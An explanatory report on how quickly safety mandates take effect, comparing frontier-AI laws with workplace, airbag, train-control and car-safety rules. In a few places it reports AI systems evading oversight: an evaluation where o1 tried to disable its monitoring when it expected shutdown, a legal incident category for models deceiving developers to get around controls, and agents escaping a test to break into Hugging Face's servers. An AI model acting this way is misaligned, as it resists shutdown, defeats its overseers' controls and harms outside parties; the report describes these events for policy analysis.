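# How fast regulatory mandates can change safety practices across AI developers

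## What does it mean for a mandate to speed up a safety practice?

A mandate is a legal duty to adopt a practice by a set date, with a penalty for failing to do so. Governments have long used mandates to spread safety practices through an industry, from seat belts in cars to outside audits of company accounts. Until recently, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models largely set their own safety practices, under voluntary pledges. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have now enacted mandates for them. Whether such a law speeds up a safety practice depends on how long the law takes to work and on what the companies would have done in the same years without it, which is much harder to observe.

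### The practices and the companies

A safety evaluation tests a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, or tests the safeguards around it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluation in which testers led OpenAI's model o1 to believe that it would be shut down. In 5% of cases, the model tried to disable the mechanism that monitored it. Developers can run evaluations themselves, pay contractors to run them, or give access to independent outsiders, who have less reason to be lenient.

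In a third-party audit, an outside body checks a developer's practices against a stated standard. The audit covers the organisation as well as the model, including how the company guards its model weights (the files of numbers that hold what a model has learned) and how it makes decisions about safety. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors need deep and secure access to information the company does not publish. They judged that no true audits of frontier AI yet existed by that standard in December 2025. Most outside assessors had only an ordinary user's access, and developers could choose whether to take part.

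Incident reporting means telling an authority about a defined kind of failure or harm within a set time. A legislature that requires it must decide which events count, what reports must contain, who must file them and who can read them, as Bommasani and colleagues set out. California's SB 53 names four kinds of "critical safety incident", according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Three require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours instead of 15 days, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

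These laws apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. California's law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York uses the same two thresholds, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The EU's extra duties start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, according to the notice reprinted in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Brundage and colleagues prefer to define the frontier by ability, as anything within a year of the best model. The definition determines which companies are counted when measuring adoption, so a practice followed by every company above one threshold may be followed by only a minority above another.

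Safety frameworks, in which developers publish how they assess and limit severe risks from their models, show how uneven adoption can be. California's legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. On one criterion, having a dedicated risk executive, Anthropic scored 75% and the median company scored zero. The scores measure written commitments, not conduct, and the sample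 excludes developers that had published no framework.

So all 12 companies could be said to publish safety frameworks, even though most of those frameworks lacked most of what a good one contains. Cost is part of the reason. Brundage and colleagues argue that a careful developer pays for its precautions, while a less careful one can make similar claims more cheaply because buyers cannot easily tell the two apart. A practice may then spread only to the companies that gain from it.

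### Five periods

The time a mandate takes to change a safety practice is the sum of five periods. First, legislators pass the law. Second, someone, usually an agency or standards body, writes the detailed rule. Third, there is a lead time between the rule's adoption and the date it becomes binding. Fourth, companies take time after that date to comply for the first time. Fifth, their actual conduct changes, though sometimes it never does.

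People who quote the speed of a law often give only one of several possible intervals. California legislators introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, and it became law on 29 September. Its duties applied from 1 January 2026, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. That was three months after enactment, almost a year after the bill's introduction, and about 15 months after the governor vetoed an earlier bill in September 2024. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it applies from 1 January 2027, nine months later.

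SB 53 moved quickly partly because it left little to do in the second period. Each large developer writes its own framework and must then comply with it, so the state does not have to draft a technical standard. This also gives each developer considerable say over what it has to do.

Even the date on which a rule starts to bind can be ambiguous. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the act entered into force in August 2024, duties for general-purpose models apply from August 2025, and enforcement of those duties starts in August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A researcher measuring how fast the EU moved could defend using any of the last three dates.

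The interval between first compliance and changed conduct is the hardest to measure. A developer can publish a safety framework quickly, but observers can't see whether the developer would hold back a profitable model over a bad evaluation result until such a result occurs. Until then, they may be seeing only paper compliance, which meets the letter of a rule without the change in practice the rule was meant to produce.

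### Measuring the gain

The effect of a mandate is the difference between observed adoption of a practice and the adoption that would have occurred without the mandate (the counterfactual). Full compliance does not by itself show that the mandate had an effect, because every developer might have adopted the practice by then anyway. The difference can be expressed in percentage points at a given date, or as the number of years earlier that adoption reaches a given level.

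Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so analysts have to model it or find a stand-in for it. A common model is the logistic curve, which describes a practice that spreads slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as only the reluctant remain:

A(t) = 1/(1 + exp(-k(t - t50)))

Here A(t) is the share of companies that have the practice at time t, t50 is the time when half of them have it, and k sets how steep the curve is. Adoption takes about 4.39 divided by k to rise from 10% to 90%.

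In an invented example, 20% of developers have adopted a practice on the day legislators start work on a mandate. Under market pressure alone (customers, insurers, reputation, voluntary pledges), adoption would take eight years to rise from 10% to 90%, so k is about 0.55 and t50 is about two and a half years away. Adoption would reach about 69% by year 4 and 95% by about year 7.9. A mandate that achieves 95% adoption in year 4 would therefore put adoption 26 points higher than the market would have by then, and reach 95% about four years sooner. A mandate that takes eight years to reach 95% would not speed up adoption, even though it would end with the same compliance rate.

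How much a mandate speeds up a safety practice depends heavily on how fast we assume developers would adopt it without one. The table varies only that assumption. Throughout, adoption starts at 20%, and the mandate brings it to 95% in year 4.

| Market's time from 10% to 90% | k | Market alone in year 4 | Market alone reaches 95% | Gain from the mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.10 | 95% | year 3.9 | none |
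| 8 years | 0.55 | 69% | year 7.9 | 26 points, about 4 years |
| 16 years | 0.27 | 43% | year 15.8 | 52 points, about 12 years |

The same law is useless in the first row and very valuable in the last. People who disagree about whether a mandate "worked" are often disagreeing about which row the industry was in, even when neither side says so.

### Codifying and technology-forcing rules

How much a mandate speeds up adoption depends as much on how common the practice already is as on how fast it is spreading. A codifying rule requires what leading companies already do. If the practice in the example had started at 60% instead of 20%, adoption would have reached 93% by year 4 without a mandate, and the mandate would have added two percentage points and brought adoption forward by about seven months. A codifying rule can be worth having despite such a small gain if the remaining companies are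 the developers most likely to cause an accident. SB 53's duty to publish a framework is largely a codifying rule.

A technology-forcing rule requires a result that no company can yet deliver at the required scale or cost. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) adds two conditions: the rule leaves the choice of technology open, and someone has shown, at least experimentally, that the result is achievable. The standard example is the US Clean Air Act of 1970, which required a 90% cut in new cars' emissions by 1975, when it was not clear how carmakers would achieve it. The government later postponed the deadline for the full cut, but the share of new cars sold in the United States with catalytic converters still rose from zero in model year 1974 to about 83% in 1975. Because adoption would be close to zero without it, a technology-forcing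 rule can increase adoption far more than a rule that codifies existing practice, though it can also be delayed or fail outright.

A mandate to audit AI developers could either codify existing practice or be technology-forcing, depending on how much a legislature asks for. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best of current practice, so a duty to meet it would codify what a few developers have already tried. The top two are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so a mandate for those would be technology-forcing. Only the highest level would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. A mandate can also fall between these cases, when the audit method exists but there are too few people to carry it out. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 required annual audits only from 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow. The Assembly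 Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* called that industry nascent.

### Where the curve misleads

Logistic curves suit populations of thousands, but Stelling and colleagues had only 12 companies to score. Each company accounts for about 8 percentage points, so an adoption rate of exactly 95% is impossible. Chance also has a large effect in a group this small. If each of 12 developers independently had a 69% chance of adopting a practice by year 4 with no mandate, 11 or 12 of them would adopt it in about one case in thirteen, and an observer could see the same result as from a successful law. In reality, developers watch and copy each other, so their decisions are not independent and sudden jumps are even more likely. One merger or new entrant also changes the percentage without any change in practice.

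The formula also assumes that every company would eventually adopt the practice without the mandate. If adoption would have stopped at 70%, the mandate's gain among the remaining 30% is permanent, and a figure in "years gained" understates it. The mandate's effect is also understated when companies that expect a law adopt the practice early, because an analyst who measures from the day the law becomes binding will attribute that early adoption to the market.

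For these reasons, a before-and-after count is weak evidence. If adoption rose from 20% to 95% while a mandate came in, the 75-point rise includes any increase the market would have produced anyway. A better design, which economists call difference-in-differences, compares the change among companies the mandate covers with the change among similar companies it doesn't. Suppose adoption among the uncovered companies rose from 20% to 69% over the same years. That 49-point rise is an estimate of what would have happened without the mandate, so the mandate's estimated effect is the remaining 26 points.

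The method assumes that without the mandate both groups would have risen by the same amount. Adoption curves can break that assumption even when the groups differ only in their starting point. On the curve in the example, a group that starts at 20% gains 49 points in four years and a group that starts at 60% gains 33, so simply comparing the gains would suggest a 16-point effect even if there were no mandate. Careful researchers therefore check whether adoption was rising by the same amount in both groups before the law took effect.

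Frontier AI has few developers outside a mandate to compare with those under one. The RAISE Act covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York, wherever the company has its headquarters, so few leading developers are likely to fall outside it. Frontier developers with revenue below $500 million are exempt from some of the duties and might serve as a comparison group, but they are smaller and poorer and would probably have moved at a different pace anyway. Better measurements of what a mandate adds come from car models, hospitals and listed companies, because there are many more of them and laws have often applied to some years before others.

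## How long does it take to make a safety rule binding?

Three of the five periods come before a rule binds anyone: passing the law, writing the detailed rule and waiting out the lead time. Together they took just under a year for California's SB 53 and 28 years for airbags in American cars.

### Workplace standards: years of rule-writing

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets safety rules for most American workplaces. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed all 58 significant standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) found that OSHA took an average of seven years and nine months to get from the first public sign of work on a standard to the final rule. Individual standards took between 15 months and 19 years.

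More than half of that time, about 54 months, passed before OSHA published a proposal. Courts require the agency to show that a standard is technologically and economically feasible, industry by industry. Its staff gather much of the evidence at worksites, which they can usually visit only if the employer agrees. Designing a survey of existing practice and getting White House approval for it takes at least a year. After publishing a proposal, OSHA holds public hearings, sometimes with cross-examination, and may then face a court challenge. Experts told GAO that shifting priorities also caused delays, because a push on one standard took staff away from others.

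The average probably understates the wait, since it covers only standards OSHA finished. In 2012 the agency was still working on a silica standard it had begun in 1997. Speed also had risks. A court later struck down the fastest of the 58 standards, a 15-month update of exposure limits.

Deadlines seem to speed up rulemaking. OSHA took 55 months on average to finish the nine standards for which Congress or a court had set a timetable, compared with about 100 months for the other 49. Some of that gap has other causes. Congress exempted at least three of the nine from steps such as public comment, and it presumably sets deadlines where political support is already strong.

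OSHA also had a much faster route at the start. The law that created it required it to adopt industry consensus standards within two years, without the usual procedure. This was possible because others had already written the standards. Most of them have not changed since, despite decades of new machinery.

### Airbags: a finished rule that kept changing

In 1969 the US Department of Transportation proposed that cars carry "passive restraints", such as airbags or automatic seat belts, which protect people without any action on their part. By 1972 it had a full rule, covering the front seats of every car built after August 1975. If the department had kept to that rule, the process would have taken six years from proposal to binding requirement.

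The U.S. Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983) recounts how a requirement for passive restraints, such as airbags, changed over about 60 rulemaking notices. Carmakers could at first choose instead to fit a device that stopped a car from starting until the front-seat occupants buckled up. Drivers hated the device, and in 1974 Congress banned any rule that relied on it. The Department of Transportation then delayed the passive-restraint deadline by a year. In 1976 Secretary William Coleman suspended the requirement because he expected the public to resist it, though he accepted that the technology worked and was affordable. His successor, Brock Adams, reinstated it in 1977, starting with large cars in model year 1982. In 1981 the next administration reopened the rule, citing the car industry's economic troubles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration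 (NHTSA) rescinded it that October.

NHTSA had an argument for rescinding the rule. In 1977 it had expected carmakers to put airbags in 60% of new cars. By 1981 they planned to use automatic belts in about 99%, and owners could detach most of those belts and leave them detached. But the Supreme Court ruled in June 1983 that the agency had not adequately justified the rescission. The court held that an agency that revokes a safety rule owes a fuller explanation than one that never made the rule. A finished rule is therefore harder to revoke than a draft is to drop, though the rescission still delayed this one by years.

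In July 1984 the Department of Transportation issued a new rule that kept the 1977 requirement "in essentially the same form", as the U.S. Department of Justice later described it. The rule applied to 10% of new cars in model year 1987, rising to all cars built after 1 September 1989, according to NHTSA's *Third Report to Congress* (1996). Carmakers could still comply with automatic seat belts instead of airbags. Congress did not specifically require airbags until 1991, and that mandate covered all cars built after 1 September 1997. By that date, nearly all new cars already had them.

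The requirement for passive restraints in every new car took effect 20 years after it was proposed and 14 years after its original 1975 deadline. Political reversals account for most of that 14-year delay. Each reversal also restarted the lead time, because carmakers stopped preparing. In October 1982, with the case still in the courts, NHTSA said that manufacturers could not practicably comply before September 1985.

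### Train control: a quick law and a slow build

Positive train control automatically slows or stops a train when its driver misses a signal or goes too fast. US accident investigators had recommended it since 1969. In September 2008, a commuter train in Los Angeles ran a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The next month, Congress passed a law requiring railroads to install the system by the end of 2015 on main lines carrying passengers or the most toxic cargoes.

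Legislators set the deadline before anyone had built the system they required. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2015) describes a system with more than 20 major components. Many were first-generation technology, and the existing ones had not been designed to work with so many others. Railroads also run trains on each other's tracks, so their systems had to work together. One large freight railroad had to coordinate this with 260 other railroads that used its lines. Only two or three vendors made each of the main parts, and some smaller railroads struggled to secure a vendor. One had trouble getting its calls returned until a large freight railroad stepped in.

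The regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration, also slowed the process. It took nearly 18 months to approve the railroads' development plans. Safety plans could exceed 5,000 pages, and the agency took about seven months to review the first one. It had 13 technical staff for the whole programme.

By September 2015, 20 of the 29 railroads that GAO interviewed expected to finish one to five years late, and three could not give a date. On 29 October 2015, Congress extended the deadline to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railroads that met certain criteria. On 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that the system was running on all 57,536 required miles. GAO had put the required network at over 68,000 miles in 2015, and railroads could win exemptions for some lines, so part of the original requirement may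 have been dropped rather than met.

The law passed a month after the crash. Completion took another 12 years and two months, nearly all of it spent designing, testing and installing equipment.

### The AI laws so far

The table sets out each stage of the main AI laws, with months rounded.

| Law and stage | From | To | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: passage | proposed 21 April 2021 | in force 1 August 2024 | 39 |
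| EU AI Act: first bans | in force 1 August 2024 | 2 February 2025 | 6 |
| EU AI Act: duties for general-purpose models | in force 1 August 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 12 |
| EU AI Act: enforcement of those duties | in force 1 August 2024 | 2 August 2026 | 24 |
| EU AI Act: stand-alone high-risk systems, original date | in force 1 August 2024 | 2 August 2026 | 24 |
| EU AI Act: stand-alone high-risk systems, new date | in force 1 August 2024 | 2 December 2027 | 40 |
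| EU AI Act: high-risk systems inside products, new date | in force 1 August 2024 | 2 August 2028 | 48 |
| California: from failed bill to successor | SB 1047 vetoed, late September 2024 | SB 53 signed 29 September 2025 | 12 |
| California SB 53: passage | introduced 7 January 2025 | signed 29 September 2025 | 9 |
| California SB 53: lead time | signed 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 3 |
| New York RAISE Act: lead time | final version signed 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 9 |
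| Illinois SB 315: lead time for audits | signed July 2026 | 2028 | about 18 |

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply 51 months after the original proposal, and those for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply after 79 months. SB 53 took 12 months from proposal to application. All three periods are shorter than OSHA's average of 93 months, which does not include any lead time before a rule applies.

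SB 53 could become binding in three months because developers write their own frameworks, so California didn't have to specify a test method or define an acceptable level of risk. The legislature had also dropped SB 1047's requirements for outside audits and a means of shutting a model down, which would have needed the most preparation. Illinois requires audits and allowed about 18 months for them. These laws tend to allow more time when a developer depends on something it can't produce itself, such as a qualified auditor or an agreed standard, although there are too few of them to establish a rule.

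### Why the EU postponed its high-risk duties

The EU AI Act's high-risk category covers AI used for tasks such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or deciding on loans, along with safety components in products such as medical devices. Its duties apply to a much wider group than the few developers of frontier models. The act states the requirements in general terms and leaves the technical detail to standards from two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC.

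Those standards fell behind schedule early. According to a timeline in the document register of the Council of the EU, the European Commission requested them in May 2023, more than a year before the act became law, and wanted them by April 2025. That month, Euronews (2025) reported that the work would run into 2026, with rounds of editing, consultation and voting still to come. The Commission then set a new deadline of August 2026, the month the duties were due to start. Even if the standards bodies had met that deadline, companies would have had almost no time to apply the standards.

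In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed to publish a standard without its final vote if the earlier consultation went well. *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this step exceptional and temporary. The consultation on one of the main standards, for quality management, had not yet opened. A month later the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk duties.

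"These standards are not ready," Renate Nikolay, a senior Commission official, told a parliamentary committee in January 2026, explaining why the Commission had sought more time (quoted in IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems*). The legislators also cite the delay to standards in the second recital of the Council of the EU's final text.

The late standards contributed to the postponement but did not make it inevitable. A standard gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply, but the duties could have applied without one, at greater cost and with more uncertainty. The Commission also missed its own deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk, and the law firm CMS also blames slow preparation by national authorities. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that some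 governments had called for a freeze on parts of the act.

The European Commission had proposed to start the duties once standards or other support were available, with a delay of no more than 16 months for stand-alone systems. During negotiations, legislators chose fixed dates instead, as the trade association Leaseurope explains, and gave those systems the full 16 months. Their duties would start in December 2027 even if the standards were finished early. That is unlikely to matter much, since CADE reports that several standards may not be ready until April 2027.

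The act's first bans and its duties for general-purpose models did not depend on these standards, and both applied on schedule. The amendment that postponed the high-risk duties also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, that ban takes effect in December 2026, little more than four months after the amendment came into force. The missing standards may not be the only reason the high-risk duties are taking longer, since bans on a few practices also affect fewer companies and may meet less resistance.

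### Would SB 1047 have saved two years?

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have required frontier developers to assess whether their models could cause mass death or cripple infrastructure, be able to shut them down, and undergo annual outside audits. An unnamed former OpenAI employee told the San Francisco news site Mission Local in September 2026 that, "very roughly", the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. The article does not explain the figure.

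Two years looks too high for most duties. SB 53 applied from the January after it was signed. If SB 1047 had done the same, it would have applied from January 2025, one year before SB 53. One year is a fair estimate of the time gained for duties that both bills covered in some form, such as incident reporting.

For audits, the delay is about two years. SB 1047 would have given developers an extra year to arrange their first audits, until January 2026. SB 53 doesn't require audits, and Illinois's requirement begins in 2028. But Brundage and colleagues judged that no true audits of frontier AI existed as late as December 2025, so the first ones under SB 1047 might have been shallow.

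The gain could be larger for some incidents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A California official said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered it. He has an interest in saying so, and no court or agency ever interpreted the bill.

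All of these estimates assume that SB 1047 would have taken effect on time and stayed in force. OpenAI's leadership and eight of California's members of Congress opposed it, and the airbag rule shows how long opponents can delay a rule after it is final. Two of those members, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing the bill. Khanna argued that regulation belongs at the federal level, but Congress has still not passed a comprehensive AI law. One year for most duties and about two for audits therefore seems a reasonable upper estimate, excluding incidents that SB 53 doesn't cover.

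### Crises and postponements

A crisis can make legislators act quickly on an idea they have ignored for decades. Train control had been on the investigators' list for 39 years when legislators passed a law within weeks of the Los Angeles crash, but the crash did not speed up the engineering. Agencies can also find emergency powers hard to use. OSHA may issue temporary standards for urgent hazards, but by 2012 it had not done so since 1983, because it struggled to assemble the evidence the law requires.

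In response to the Hugging Face attack, California legislators held a hearing on 10 August 2026, the state's attorney general announced an investigation, and OpenAI's leaders called for a stronger SB 53. The state could widen the reporting duty fairly quickly, since developers already have a state office to report to. New audit or containment requirements would take longer if they depended on methods that nobody has yet developed.

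Legislators also postpone deadlines often enough that a date in a statute is only a first estimate. Congress extended the train control deadline nine weeks before it fell due, and the EU published its amendment nine days before the high-risk duties would have applied. The original lead time for train control was about seven years, and the extensions added five, or roughly 70%. For stand-alone high-risk AI systems, the EU added 16 months to the original 24, or 67%. The similar percentages may be a coincidence, but legislators faced much the same pressure in both cases, because enforcing a deadline when most companies are unready means penalising most of an industry. Companies that foresee this have less reason to prepare.

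Congress let a railroad use the last two years of the extension only if it met specific criteria by the end of 2018. The EU's new dates, by contrast, apply to every company, regardless of how much it has done to prepare.

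## Did car safety features spread faster under mandates or in the market?

Cars offer the closest thing to a direct comparison of mandates and markets, because US regulators required some safety features, carmakers voluntarily agreed to add others, and the rest spread according to buyer demand. Mandates seem to have brought features to all new cars a few years sooner than the market would have, mainly by making optional features standard. But mandates for new cars could not speed up the replacement of old ones, which takes about two decades.

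### Counting new cars and old ones

Most of the figures come from the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI). American car insurers fund both HLDI and its sister organisation, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which runs crash tests. HLDI's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2012) matches a list of which car models offered each feature in each year to registration records.

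This produced two adoption curves. The first is the share of new models with the feature. It tends to be higher than the feature's share of new-car sales, because new features usually start on luxury cars and the curve gives a slow-selling luxury car the same weight as a bestseller. The second is the share of all registered vehicles with the feature. HLDI projects that share with a regression on calendar year and model year, assuming that carmakers sell 10 million new vehicles a year and that owners scrap old ones at the same rate as in the past.

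Both curves can overstate the spread of a feature that buyers must pay extra for, because the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) counts a feature as "available" on a car if it was standard or optional, even if the buyer declined it. HLDI's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) corrects for this using data from 13 manufacturers. Automatic emergency braking was available on 36% of registered vehicles in 2023, but only about 28% had it.

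In 2010, about 1% of registered vehicles offered forward collision warning, which alerts a driver to an imminent crash. HLDI projected that the share would reach 95% in about 2050 on the existing trend, or in 2034 if every new car had the feature from model year 2013. An immediate mandate could therefore have brought that date forward by at most about 16 years, and replacing the older cars would still have taken 21. Safety features are commonly found to take 30 years to spread, largely because Americans keep their cars for a long time.

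A mandate for new cars doesn't control how long old cars stay on the road. In 2012 HLDI expected electronic stability control to reach 95% of registered vehicles in 2029. By 2024 it expected 2034, although the mandate had taken full effect on schedule. The date probably moved both because owners are keeping old cars longer and because HLDI changed its model. An AI developer can apply a new practice across the company without waiting for customers to replace old products, so new cars are a better comparison for AI laws than all registered vehicles.

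### Antilock brakes and side airbags

Carmakers have sold modern antilock brakes, which stop a car's wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, since model year 1985. NHTSA never required them on cars, and early research did not find a safety benefit. Still, HLDI predicted that they would be available on 95% of registered vehicles by 2015, after 30 years. It predicted that drivers' front airbags, which Congress mandated, would take 32 years to reach the same share. *New Safety Tech Takes Decades to Hit Entire Car Market* (2012) reports that HLDI said mandates could speed up adoption but cited antilock brakes as a counterexample.

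The example shows that a mandate isn't necessary, but a two-year difference is too small to show that the market was faster. Regulation may also have helped antilock brakes spread at the end. Stability control is an extension of antilock braking, so a rule requiring stability control would have brought antilock brakes to any models that still lacked them.

Stability control and side airbags are a closer comparison. Stability control brakes individual wheels to help a driver out of a skid. Both features appeared in model year 1995. By model year 2000, side airbags were standard on 24% of new models and stability control on 10%. By model year 2010, stability control had caught up, at 91% compared with 92% for side airbags. The stability control mandate had begun to apply during the last two years of that period.

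Side airbags did not spread through the market alone, however. In December 2003 carmakers promised that half of their vehicles would meet new side-impact criteria by September 2007, and all of them by September 2009. NHTSA then issued a crash-test rule that in practice required side airbags, but after a delay, carmakers did not have to start complying until around September 2010. The comparison is therefore between a mandated feature and one that spread under an industry pledge and a pending rule.

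### What did the stability control mandate add?

In 2005, Congress ordered NHTSA to write a stability control rule. NHTSA proposed one in September 2006 and finished it in April 2007. The rule required the feature on 55% of each carmaker's new light vehicles in model year 2009, 75% in 2010, 95% in 2011 and all of them in 2012, with some exceptions for small manufacturers.

NHTSA's stability control rule required little that carmakers were not already doing. In *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017), the legal scholars Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst report that 29% of new light vehicles had stability control in model year 2006 and that carmakers planned to reach 71% by model year 2011. About 98% of existing systems met the new standard. NHTSA first proposed a quota of 30% for 2009, then raised it to 55% after seeing six manufacturers' production plans.

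Those plans make it possible to estimate adoption without the mandate. The table extends them along a straight line and a logistic curve, both of which pass through 29% in 2006 and 71% in 2011.

| Model year | Minimum under the rule | No mandate, straight line | No mandate, logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 55% | 54% | 54% |
| 2010 | 75% | 63% | 63% |
| 2011 | 95% | 71% | 71% |
| 2012 | 100% | 79% | 78% |
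| 2013 | 100% | 88% | 83% |
| 2014 | 100% | 96% | 88% |
| 2015 | 100% | 100% | 91% |

The mandate added almost nothing to adoption in its first year and 24 percentage points in its third. Adoption reached 95% about three years earlier than in the straight-line projection and nearly six years earlier than in the logistic one. Mashaw and Harfst also extended the trend and concluded that carmakers would probably have reached full adoption between 2012 and 2015 without the mandate, which implies a gain of three years at most. They could not check this against individual companies' plans because NHTSA treats those plans as trade secrets.

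Summed over all years, the gap between the rule and the two counterfactuals equals about 0.7 to 1.2 years' worth of new cars. At HLDI's figure of 10 million new vehicles a year, that is 7 to 12 million cars that would otherwise have lacked stability control.

The gain in lives could still be large. NHTSA estimated that stability control on every light vehicle would save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year. Over their lifetimes, one year's new cars save roughly as many lives as a fully equipped fleet saves in a year. By that reckoning, the mandate saved between 4,000 and 11,000 lives in total. NHTSA credited the rule with saving 1,547 to 2,534 lives every year, but as Mashaw and Harfst point out, that assumes carmakers would never have gone beyond equipping 71% of new vehicles. Ford had already announced that it would equip all of its own.

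These estimates could be too low, because carmakers made their plans after Congress had ordered a rule. Some may have planned for 71% because they expected a mandate, in which case the share would have been lower without one. The estimates could also be too high, since the quotas only set a minimum. In model year 2010, when the quota was 75%, stability control was already standard on 91% of new models. That share isn't weighted by sales, so it may overstate how far carmakers were ahead of the quota, but it suggests that many were not waiting for the deadline.

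### Did the regulator only follow the industry?

Mashaw and Harfst see stability control as part of a wider pattern. In its early years, NHTSA wrote rules that forced carmakers to develop safety technology they did not want to sell. After defeats in court and years of political fights, the longest over airbags, it largely stopped writing new rules. When it started again around 2000, it mostly required what carmakers were already installing or had promised to install. Mashaw and Harfst examined eight major safety rules from 2002 to 2011 and found that all eight largely did this. They doubt that the rules caused many of the benefits NHTSA claimed. Without the rules, they write, American vehicle safety technology "might have looked almost the same".

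The side-impact rule is one of Mashaw and Harfst's examples. NHTSA proposed it six months after carmakers had made their own promise, which covered only the driver's head. The rule went somewhat further, adding the front passenger and measuring forces on the chest and abdomen. Mashaw and Harfst think carmakers would have protected the passenger anyway, since they feared lawsuits and were competing to offer more airbags. A later rule, meant to keep people from being thrown out of side windows, required larger airbag curtains than many cars had, but gave carmakers until September 2017 to fit them.

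Following the industry helped NHTSA make rules quickly. Carmakers had little reason to sue over rules that matched their own plans, and judges would have found it hard to call such rules impractical. The stability control rule took seven months from proposal to final text. OSHA's workplace standards, which often require employers to change what they do, took more than three years on average from proposal to final rule. A regulator can therefore write a rule quickly when it requires little change from the industry, but such a rule also adds little.

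Defenders of mandates reply that the market is worst at getting a feature into the last cars without it. Features start on expensive cars, and a buyer of a cheap model may be unable to buy them at any price. When NHTSA announced its 2024 braking rule, it argued that the feature should be "standard, rather than a luxury". The rear camera is the best evidence for this argument.

### Rear cameras and the features sold beside them

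NHTSA has required rear cameras on new light vehicles since May 2018. Blind-spot monitoring, which warns a driver of a vehicle alongside, has no mandate. Each feature was at one point available on about six in ten new models, but usually at extra cost. The table compares them and four others, using HLDI's 2024 figures for new models. The last column shows the average yearly rise in the share of models on which the feature was standard.

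| Feature | Main route | Starting year: standard (optional) | Standard in model year 2023 | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear camera | mandate | 2011: 10% (53%) | 98% | 7 |
| Automatic emergency braking | pledge | 2015: 6% (33%) | 78% | 9 |
| High-beam assist | market | 2016: 6% (38%) | 69% | 9 |
| Lane departure warning | market | 2014: 2% (32%) | 65% | 7 |
| Blind-spot monitoring | market | 2016: 7% (54%) | 52% | 6 |
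| Rear parking sensors | market | 2004: 6% (18%) | 53% | 2 |

The figure for rear cameras understates how fast they spread, because it includes several years when adoption was already near 100%. If cameras had reached 98% by model year 2019, the first full year under the mandate, adoption rose by about 11 percentage points a year until then.

Seven years after their respective starting points, the rear camera was compulsory, while blind-spot monitoring was standard on 52% of new models, optional on 38% and not offered on 10%. Parking sensors were standard on only 53% of models after 28 years on the market, so demand for easier parking seems unlikely to explain the camera's faster spread by itself. The mandate probably sped up the rear camera by several years, and most of the gain came from cars whose buyers would otherwise have had to pay extra.

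The case that the pledge sped up the adoption of automatic emergency braking looks weaker in this table, because high-beam assist, which dips the headlights for oncoming traffic, spread just as fast without a pledge. But the two features are not fully independent, since carmakers often use the same windscreen camera for braking, lane warnings and headlights, so a promise to fit one makes the others cheaper.

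IIHS's *Automakers accelerate push to make vehicles safer* (2019) reports that rear cameras spread faster after they were mandated, and automatic braking spread faster after automakers pledged to adopt it. Both also spread faster than other features. However, IIHS had helped arrange the pledge, and before-and-after comparisons are weak evidence. Features left to the market spread by anywhere from 2 to 9 percentage points a year, so differences between features matter at least as much as whether they spread through a mandate, a pledge or the market.

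Some economists would leave driver assistance to the market even though they think it works very well. Maheshri, Winston and Wu (2024), in *AI at the Wheel*, studied crashes in Texas from 2010 to 2018. They used the fact that carmakers added packages of driver assistance, including automatic braking, to different versions of the same model in different years. They estimate that having a package available cut a vehicle's accidents by more than half and its fatal accidents by nearly two thirds. They argue that buyers seem to know this and pay for it, so a mandate would mainly burden people who value the features at less than they cost.

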